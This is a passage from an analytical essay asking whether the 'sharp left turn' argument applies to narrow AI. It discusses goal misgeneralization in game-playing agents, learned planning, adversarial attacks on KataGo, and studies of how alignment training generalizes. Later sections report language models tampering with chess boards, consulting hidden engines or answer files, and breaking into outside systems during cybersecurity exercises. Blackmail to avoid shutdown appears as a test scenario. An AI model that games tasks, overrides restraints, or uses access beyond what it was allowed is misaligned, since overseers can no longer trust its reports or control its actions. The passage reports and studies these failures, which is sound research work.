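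The value *v* is a stand-in for winning, and it could fail much as redness did. Suppose the network overrates positions with an extra queen. It will steer toward them, and it will be checkmated in some of them. Those games count as losses under the rules, so (*z* − *v*)² rises and training lowers the estimate. This correction works no matter how strange the positions become. Byrnes attributes AlphaZero's ability to learn without human data to this built-in detector of checkmate. The greenhouse had no such test, because the loss could not distinguish ripeness from redness.

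AlphaZero may be safe because it is narrow or because it has an exact test of success. An equally narrow program without such a test helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a company wants a chess program that beginners will enjoy, and trains it to keep people playing for as long as possible. The program may learn to drag out games it has already won, which keeps people at the board without pleasing them. It is as narrow as AlphaZero, but the rules of chess don't measure enjoyment, so being narrow doesn't ensure that it does what the company wants.

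Now suppose the test is exact, but the player is a language model with access to the computer running the game. The model could edit the file that records where the pieces are, which the rules were never meant to cover. The rules would still score the final position correctly, but the score doesn't depend on how that position came about, so cheating would earn full marks.

AlphaZero therefore needs both an exact test and narrow actions to keep its goal in line with winning. The test stays exact because AlphaZero can only make legal moves. Its narrowness alone makes it harmless outside chess, since even a badly wrong goal would only make it play badly.

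Byrnes thinks exact tests exist only in certain areas, such as chess, video games and formal mathematics, where the program Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. Law, military strategy and running a business have no such tests. People make progress in those fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Byrnes expects the sharp left turn to come when an AI has discernment in every domain.

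When the essay appeared in January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not yet accumulate knowledge to any significant degree. A model could notice and drop a bad idea during a conversation, but this didn't permanently change what it knew. Byrnes also mentioned that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but AI results in mathematics have since made that remark out of date. Byrnes's distinction between fields with and without an exact test doesn't depend on either observation.

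On this account, a narrow system can improve rapidly, with no obvious limit, and stay aligned if an exact test covers its whole domain. Without such a test, further learning leads the system into more situations where a wrong goal becomes apparent, but these are all of one kind, like the additional aisles in the greenhouse. The abrupt transition Soares describes would require learning that also uncovers options of a different kind, like the sprayer.

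### When a planner replaces a set of habits

So far the robot's goal has stayed the same while its situation changed. Training could also change the goal itself by replacing a loose mixture of habits with a coherent planner, as Mikhail Samin describes in *Sharp Left Turn*, the review of Soares's essay. The network stores the planner's goal differently from the purpose the habits served, so nothing carries that purpose over to the planner.

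Samin suggests two ways this could happen. The parts of the network that are slightly better at planning could gain influence at each training step until the whole network works the way they do. Or the change could resemble grokking, in which a network that has relied on a patchwork solution switches fairly suddenly to a general one.

This mechanism needs only one domain. Suppose the tomato robot learned early in training to avoid the seedbeds because the soft soil slowed it down. The owner likes this habit because it protects the seedlings. With more training, the robot starts comparing whole routes and finds that it can collect more tomatoes per hour by cutting across the seedbeds. The loss measures only missed tomatoes, so the habit disappears and the score improves. The robot has become more coherent and less aligned, even though its knowledge is still limited to the greenhouse.

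A sharp left turn can happen only if planning improves the system's score and the score leaves out something that the system's old habits protected. A program that labels photographs meets only the second condition, since it has no alternative courses of action to compare. AlphaZero meets only the first, because it benefits from a planning procedure that its engineers wrote, but the rules of the game already specify everything they wanted from it.

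One objection is that Samin was plainly thinking of general systems. The review mentions parts of a network that are close to being "generally smart". It lists situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training, as one of their advantages. These features make the outcome worse because they allow a planner to acquire goals that concern its own survival or its operators. A narrow planner that can represent only aisles, fruit and soil can't acquire such goals, even though the mechanism is the same.

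The account is also speculative. Samin describes it as a set of intuitions, says they do not come from working on the problem, and reports no experiment. Training would preserve some old habits, since if dropping one raised the loss, further training would restore it, so only the parts of alignment that the loss does not measure are at risk.

### The view that alignment carries further than skill

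Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, both AI researchers, reject the asymmetry even for general systems. Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training, are usually small and simple additions to a much larger network. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad, whereas uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.

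Millidge adds that people discuss their values constantly, so a model that learns from human writing picks up an understanding of them almost automatically. This part of the argument bears most on narrow systems. The tomato robot has never read anything, so it can't learn that people grow tomatoes to eat, and can't infer from this that a ripe yellow one is worth picking and a red bucket isn't. If Millidge is right, general systems have a protection against premise 3 that narrow ones lack.

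A system can understand what people want without wanting it too. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a reply on the other side, argues that neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions helps intelligent behavior carry over from training to new situations, but helps aligned behavior much less. On this view, misunderstanding what its supervisors intended is not the main danger. Millidge also concedes that a model that optimizes directly against a reward model may find its flaws, especially if the model is much more powerful than the network judging it, and does not claim to understand fully how to give a system values.

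Pope's argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* is closer to engineering. Pope lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways of tuning a network's training, and expects that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques. Pope points out that anyone can test this by picking one of each at random and trying them together. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. But the advances were fairly small, so they are weak evidence about a large jump in ability.

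Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because feedback loops could move them away from human values. This is close to Byrnes's concern. But Pope doubts that such a system could become competent in a new domain without gathering data from it, and so expects gains to be less general and easier to notice than Soares does.

Since then, researchers have measured how far alignment training generalizes in language models, with mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation, another on as many documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a control skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no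 safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the version trained on aligned AIs did best and the one trained on misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. In conversations, those two versions behaved about equally well. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three were not significantly different. In this experiment, the effect faded as the tests became less like the training documents.

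*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Anthropic. Claude models were tested on fictional dilemmas in which they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas only reduced its misconduct rate from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the training examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

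A very different set of examples, in which the model advised people facing dilemmas but faced none itself, did better still. Training on 3 million tokens, or fragments of text, of this material improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. In related experiments, documents about Claude's intended character also improved its behaviour, and the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

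The two laboratories used different documents, models and later training, so it isn't clear why documents about AI helped at Anthropic and not at OpenAI. Another OpenAI group had more success by rewarding good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 alignment tests from outside the training data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When they confined this 5% to conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

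Some evidence also suggests that fixes keep working on larger models, as Pope would expect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed remedies for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best remedies also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

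*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to the tomato example. Two models were first trained, each on documents about a different specification of how it should behave, and then given identical alignment training. They adopted different values. The examples in the alignment training were compatible with more than one set of values, as premise 3 would lead us to expect, and the earlier documents determined which set each model adopted. Developers can therefore influence the outcome deliberately.

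Together, these experiments make premise 3 look too strong for language models, since some training does make them behave more as developers intended, well beyond the examples used. They don't refute the sharp left turn, because none of them tests a model through a sudden jump to abilities far beyond its training. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they have no systematic evidence of how their methods will work in more capable models.

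These methods offer even less reassurance about narrow systems, because they all rely on a model's grasp of language. Developers can explain to Claude why blackmail is wrong, but a weather model can't understand an explanation. With a narrow system, developers have to rely on the score used in training, the data, and whatever tests they can devise.

### Restraints that a narrow system can get around

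Premise 4 is that greater competence defeats trained restraints. Whether it applies to a narrow system depends on what the restraint is about. AlphaZero can't represent shutdown, so however good it becomes at chess, it can't discover that avoiding shutdown would help it win.

Some restraints do lie inside the system's domain. For example, a trading program might learn not to put more than a tenth of its money into any one company, a limit meant to keep it from betting too much on a single outcome. As the program improves, it may discover that the shares of five oil companies rise and fall together, and put a tenth of its money into each. Half of its money is then effectively in one bet, even though every purchase follows the rule. The program gets around the restraint because this raises its profits, and it needs to know only about prices to do so.

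A system can learn to resist shutdown without understanding what shutdown is. Suppose the tomato robot's operator switches it off from a panel in the west aisle, and the robot misses fruit while it is off. Training may then teach it to avoid the west aisle, because trips there tend to end with a low score. This is a failure to accept shutdown, but it is a habit that depends on where the panel was during training, and it stops helping once the owner moves the panel. Getting better at picking tomatoes wouldn't turn this habit into a plan to keep the operator away from the panel. To make such a plan, the robot would have to work out what the panel does and what the operator is likely to do next.

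Soares gives another reason to link competence with resistance. According to Byrnes's summary of an exchange with another researcher, Soares argues that open-ended learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes is unsure about this. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the general claim, since it generates, selects and accumulates without reflecting on anything. But AlphaZero doesn't have to judge its own ideas, because the rules of chess determine whether it wins. Soares could still be right about systems that do have to, and Byrnes expects those systems to bring about the turn.

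Premise 4 therefore applies to restraints that a system can represent and has some way to evade. The restraints that matter most to the sharp left turn argument are accepting correction and accepting shutdown. These concern people and computers, and few narrow systems represent either people or computers. Self-driving cars are a borderline case because they represent people on the road but don't need to represent their developers.

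### Irreversible harm and organized opposition

Premise 5, that the system can do irreversible harm, does not always require general reasoning. The tomato robot ruined 5,000 tomatoes with one move. A program that only balances the load on an electricity grid could destroy equipment that takes months to replace, and people could die in the resulting blackout.

The harm that Soares predicts is different because the AI has to succeed while people are trying to stop it. After the first blackout, engineers would disconnect the grid program and operate the grid by hand. The program could do nothing about this, because its only skill is balancing loads. To prevail, a system would have to anticipate whatever its opponents tried next, in any domain. Superhuman skill in one domain would be little help, because opponents could cut the system's power, pass a law, or exploit a flaw in its software.

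The best objection is that a system could cause a catastrophe without defeating its opponents if its first action is harmful enough. A narrow program that designs proteins might design one that is extremely dangerous and that nobody could contain after its release. The program would only output the design, though, so someone else would have to make the protein and release it, by mistake or on purpose. Better alignment might not prevent this, since the program could be doing exactly what its user asked. A takeover against determined human resistance is the part of the argument that most clearly depends on general reasoning.

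## What trained game-playing agents show about goals and capabilities

The tomato robot is an invented example, but researchers have trained real agents that make the same kind of mistake. Each agent in this section learned only one type of video game, puzzle or board game, and none had read any text, so general reasoning can't explain their mistakes.

### Skilful agents that pursue the wrong thing

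Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define this failure as occurring when a system in a new situation still has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further training would make it do the task well. The definition excludes systems that break down. It concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not the system contains any representation of its goal.

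The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

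The researchers then repeated the training with the coin at a random position in a small share of the levels. When the share was 2%, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. Developers can therefore fix a wrong goal of this kind by changing a small share of the training levels, provided they know which two goals to separate.

A small amount of variety helped less in a maze game, where a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, but the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

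In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the developers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training levels distinguished those two goals.

In the remaining game, each key opened one chest, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its on-screen inventory.

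The agent had learned to seek keys for their own sake, although its behavior looks like an instrumental incentive because keys are a means to open chests. If the incentive were instrumental, the agent would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough to open every chest. Seeking keys for their own sake takes less intelligence than working out what they are for.

Saying that the CoinRun agent had the goal of going right is also a simplification. One part of the agent chose its moves, and another part, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was at the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. Langosco and colleagues then altered the wall to let the character pass through. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there, but this one went through all 114 times it reached the wall,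 so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also showed how to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown mathematically. They take a path *τ* through a grid and calculate how likely it would be if an agent with some goal *R* had produced it, averaged over the possible goals:

*p*(*τ* | agent) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

Here *η*(*R*) is the probability of each goal before anyone sees the path. The researchers then made the same calculation for a device that follows fixed rules and has no goal, and compared the two. A direct path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, the same as a direct path to the correct place. A path that mostly wandered at random had a probability of about 7%. The researchers generated these paths to imitate each kind of failure and did not take them from trained agents.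 The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it clarifies the distinction but does not provide a usable test.

The researchers caused the distribution shift in all of these games, but Shah and colleagues describe an agent that caused one itself by becoming more skilful. It earned a reward for each tree it cut down in a small grid world, where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continuously, and the researchers never reset the world. At first it rarely cut down a tree, so about ten were usually standing, and it earned more whenever it got better at cutting. As it became more skilful, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to spare trees when few were left.

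Of these experiments, this one most resembles a sharp left turn, because the agent's growing skill led it into the situation where its mistake mattered. The agent recovered only because a few trees eventually grew back. In other runs, the researchers made extinction permanent, and the agent still destroyed every tree.

But it isn't clear that this agent had the wrong goal. An agent aiming for the most wood in the long run would have done the same if it hadn't yet learned how trees regrow. Its mistake would then have been a false belief, which running out of trees eventually corrected. The CoinRun experiment is better evidence for premise 3, because the agent could get around the level easily and still didn't go to the coin.

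### How training determines which goal an agent learns

Some games need a larger share of unusual training levels than CoinRun's 2% before agents learn the intended goal. For *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid games, including versions of the cheese maze and of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal called for different actions. With ordinary training, the agents followed the proxy goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third.

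If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the corner still gets 99% of the possible reward. The threshold can be so high because training is never perfect, and an agent this close to the maximum may not improve further.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result on a given level *θ*:

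*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max *V*(*π*′; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*)

Here *π* is the agent's way of choosing actions, *V* is the reward it can expect, and the maximum is over every other way *π*′ of choosing actions. The agent that runs to the corner has no regret on 99% of levels and high regret on the rest. In regret-based training, a second program selects levels where the agent's regret is high, so it keeps presenting levels with the cheese outside the corner until the agent learns to go for the cheese. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest possible, its score will be within *ε* of the best possible after any distribution shift within the game.

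Real training programs only approximate this ideal. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the two goals, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced version did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly. When it estimated that score from the agent's past results instead, it did worse than ordinary training at keys and chests. The agent had rarely scored well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do on them.

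For narrow systems, regret-based training is a partial substitute for the explanations that developers can give a language model. Developers don't need to guess the proxy goal in advance, but they need levels where the proxy and intended goals lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct on those levels. A simulator can often provide the levels if the domain is small. But the method wouldn't help the chess program that drags out games to keep beginners at the board, because its reward is wrong in every game.

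In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied choices on which training provided no guidance. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Next, they put two objects in each maze, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

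The agents' choices could have been erratic, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score *s* for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 1 means about 73%. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of cases.

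The agents also still valued features of their first object after the second stage of training, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce an agent with significantly different preferences.

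An agent's goal in new situations thus depends on its whole training history, not only its most recent reward. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from that history with good accuracy, which could eventually let developers anticipate a wrong goal. However, the model is based on toy mazes, and results differ even among these. Shape usually influenced the choices of Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, whereas colour had more influence on the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line.

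### Search that networks learn for themselves

A wrong goal is more dangerous in a system that plans than in one that only has habits, because a planner can find new ways to achieve that goal. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not show that their agents learned to search. Learned search develops inside a network during training, unlike AlphaZero's search procedure, which its engineers wrote.

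In 2019 a group of alignment researchers argued that varied environments favour learned search and that restricted tasks discourage it. Training can prepare a good response to each situation in advance, or it can produce a network that works out a response when the situation arises. Suppose there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different response, and training can do a total amount *P* of optimization. Producing a network that can do an amount *x* of its own optimization in every situation uses up *f*(*x*), and training divides the remainder among the *N* situations. Each situation then receives a total of

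(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model predicts that training will favour whatever value of *x* makes this largest.

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search uses 100 of it. With 10 situations, preparing all the responses in advance provides 100 units for each, while putting everything into search provides only 10. With 1,000 situations, preparation provides just 1 unit for each, and search still provides 10. Search is the better choice when there are more than 100 situations.

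On this basis, the researchers suggested that developers could make learned search less likely by building many separate AI services, each with a restricted task. But *N* is the number of situations, and a single domain can contain few or many. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network can do so without search. Chess has far more positions than training could cover, and the researchers give it as an example of a game that seems to require search. They add that a preference for simple solutions could produce search even when training includes only one long maze, because a method for solving mazes may be simpler than a list of all the turns. A narrow system can therefore be likely to learn search.

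Later studies found learned planning in narrow systems. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network in these studies learned the game from rewards, without a built-in search procedure. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that changing the plans inside this kind of network changes what the agent does.

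Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels in the network each stand for a direction, and strong activity in one of them at a square means the network plans to move a box from that square in that direction. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. It cuts back paths that run into obstacles, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

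Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths. Its planning skill therefore had some potential to work on much larger boards than it had trained on, but it needed this change to do so.

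Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They studied the network without the program's hand-written search procedure. In difficult puzzles, they used a probe to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the information the network had stored on the square where that later move would end. This typically did as much damage as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%, while replacing the information on most other squares did much less. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

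These studies show that a network can learn to plan without being a general reasoner, but they show much less about goals. The Sokoban network plans routes to the marked squares and Leela looks ahead along winning lines, so both plan for the intended result in the positions tested, though Jenner and colleagues deliberately used puzzles that Leela solves. To find out whether a planning network has a proxy goal, researchers would need to test it in situations where the proxy and intended goals lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

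A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favour the winning move but the network outputs another. By similar criteria, Leela solves 23,601 puzzles. Look-ahead works normally in the puzzles it fails, but the last layers shift toward safe play, and 87.3% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers reduced the network's emphasis on countering the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

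Safe play could be seen as a proxy goal here, since it usually helps a player win but doesn't in these puzzles. However, Leela also estimates who will win, and in 97% of the puzzles it gave the position after the correct move a better chance than the position after the move it chose. Its habit of playing safe overrode these estimates. Sandmann and colleagues also calculated what training would have rewarded in these positions, and on average the correct move would have received 93.1% of the weight. They conclude that the failure lay in the network rather than in its objective.

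This complicates Samin's suggestion that training could turn a loose collection of habits into a coherent planner. Leela's network still has both habits and the ability to plan after extensive training. Its safe habits give good results in ordinary games, so training put little pressure on the network to lose them. We can't infer from this one network what would happen in a much more capable one, but it shows that a network can learn to plan without its plans determining everything it does.

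### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go programs are a well-documented case of the reverse of a sharp left turn, in which a system's skill fails after a distribution shift while its goal stays intact. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

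The researchers' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a second attacker against this improved version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7% of games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it, without computer assistance, to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

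KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended version with 4,096 steps of search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training new attackers that could adapt to each one. The first defence was longer training on ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had already received. In the second, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame.

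| Program | Search steps per move | Games lost to the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended (Wang and colleagues) | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two training defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to attackers it had already faced, and one new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search but only 4% when it used 4,096. But each defended program remained vulnerable to new variations of the attack that human players would handle easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging whether groups of stones are safe that works in its own games but fails when the stones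 form a ring.

One reason to think KataGo was still playing to win is its own estimate of the result. For most of a losing game, it typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the attacker captured the ring. KataGo was therefore mistaken about the position. If it had been pursuing some other goal, it could have lost while judging the position correctly.

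The other reason is that more search helped. The undefended KataGo lost 97.3% of games with 4,096 steps of search and 72% with ten million. More search makes a program better at achieving its goal, so this improvement suggests that KataGo was aiming to win. Planning further ahead would only have made the CoinRun agent better at reaching the right-hand end of the level.

KataGo chooses moves partly by its network's estimate of winning, which could itself be called a proxy goal, so capability errors and goal errors are similar here. But the estimate is a prediction about the result of the game, so it falls when the search goes far enough ahead to include the capture of the ring. Looking further ahead would never have led the CoinRun agent's critic to assign value to the coin.

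Like AlphaZero, KataGo has an exact test of winning, so its failures also show a limit of such tests. A game's result can correct a wrong estimate of a position only if similar positions come up in training.

Even the modest version of premise 2, that a narrow system's skill will carry over to new situations in its own domain, is therefore less secure than it seems. KataGo's superhuman skill carried over to almost any position that arises in normal play, but it broke down when an opponent searched for positions that KataGo would misjudge. Players had used the program for about three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. A system trying to overcome human resistance would face opponents with every reason to search for its weaknesses too.

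### The limits of evidence from games

The experiments show that a system that isn't a general reasoner can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. They don't show how common this is, because researchers designed most of the training levels so that a proxy goal would work as well or nearly as well as the intended one. KataGo and Leela, by contrast, had the right objective but gaps in their skill.

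None of these results tests premise 4 or premise 5, because the agents had no representation of an operator or of shutdown and could only make moves in a game. The most destructive agent cut down every tree in a simulation, and the researchers could start a new one at any time.

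## When a limited task fails to limit the system

The agents trained on video games, puzzles and board games could only make moves. A general language model that plays the same games may be able to do many other things, and giving it a small task doesn't remove those options. Training a general model on a single subject can also change its behaviour on every other subject. Most narrow systems have no options outside their task, but in one experiment a very simple optimizer used something outside the domain its designers had in mind.

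### General models that tampered with chess games

Stockfish can't cheat at chess, because all it can do is choose moves. According to TIME, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran hundreds of trials with each of seven language models between January 10 and February 13, 2025, to test what they would do when they had to beat Stockfish. Stockfish played much better than any of the models, so they had almost no chance of winning fairly.

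OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat at chess in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. In one losing game, it wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", then altered the stored board to give itself a winning position. The other five models did not try to cheat unless the researchers gave them hints.

The journalist Chris Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that the models entered their moves through a command line. This let them do more than play chess, and they had enough knowledge of computers to work out how it might help them win.

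The percentages are approximate because companies often change their models without announcing it. In an early version of the test, o1-preview cheated more often than it did later. The differences between models are more informative. The more powerful o1 didn't cheat at all, but the later o3 cheated in 88% of runs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026). So a model's tendency to tamper doesn't simply rise with its ability.

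The instructions may also have encouraged the behaviour, since a model told to beat an unbeatable opponent could conclude that any method is acceptable. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility using a chess test that Dean Valentine had published earlier that year. In Valentine's test, the model can reach a chess engine, but consulting it during the game counts as cheating. The model was originally told that the test measures the ability to beat the best chess programs. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions to say that the test measures chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with each rate based on 20 games.

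Much of the cheating in Valentine's test therefore depended on how the models interpreted the request. But some models cheat even when the task makes it fairly clear that they should do their own work. In Phan and colleagues' own chess and Go games, the model started from a favourable position against another language model. GPT-6 Sol tried to consult the hidden engine in 82% of games and Grok 4.7 tried to in all of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never consulted it.

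The benchmark also includes tasks even more limited than chess. In one, the model has to find the two prime factors of a 16-digit number. An ordinary factoring program would do this almost instantly and couldn't do anything else. The language models were given the task as a test of patience in a mock job interview. They weren't allowed to run code, and the answers were in a file elsewhere on the computer. On this task and a similar number puzzle, six of the nine models cheated every time, by running code or finding the answer file. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 10% of the time.

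These models often understand what the user wants. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs because doing so would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in the next step. This supports the claim, raised against Millidge's argument, that a system can learn what people value without acting on it.

The results partly support premise 4, that greater competence defeats trained restraints. Having to do one's own work is a restraint that gets in the way of almost any difficult task. On matched tasks, three newer models found more of the planted opportunities to cheat than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and exploited more of those they found. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason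 substantially increased how often they met the letter of a task by unintended means. The paper reports this behaviour in most of its eight settings, five of which did not involve coding.

However, Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than several of the models in CheatBench and had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11%. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 47% to 3%, though Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. Greater ability gives a model more ways around a restraint, but the model's training and instructions still affect whether it uses them.

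General models have also caused harm outside test environments while doing limited jobs. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve one secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, had treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures. The September assessment found two kinds of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely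 harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its exercise. The models caused harm by pursuing a small assigned goal in a much larger environment than anyone had intended.

### Training on one subject can change a model everywhere

Training a general model further on one subject, which developers might do in the hope of making it narrow, can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, a result known as emergent misalignment.

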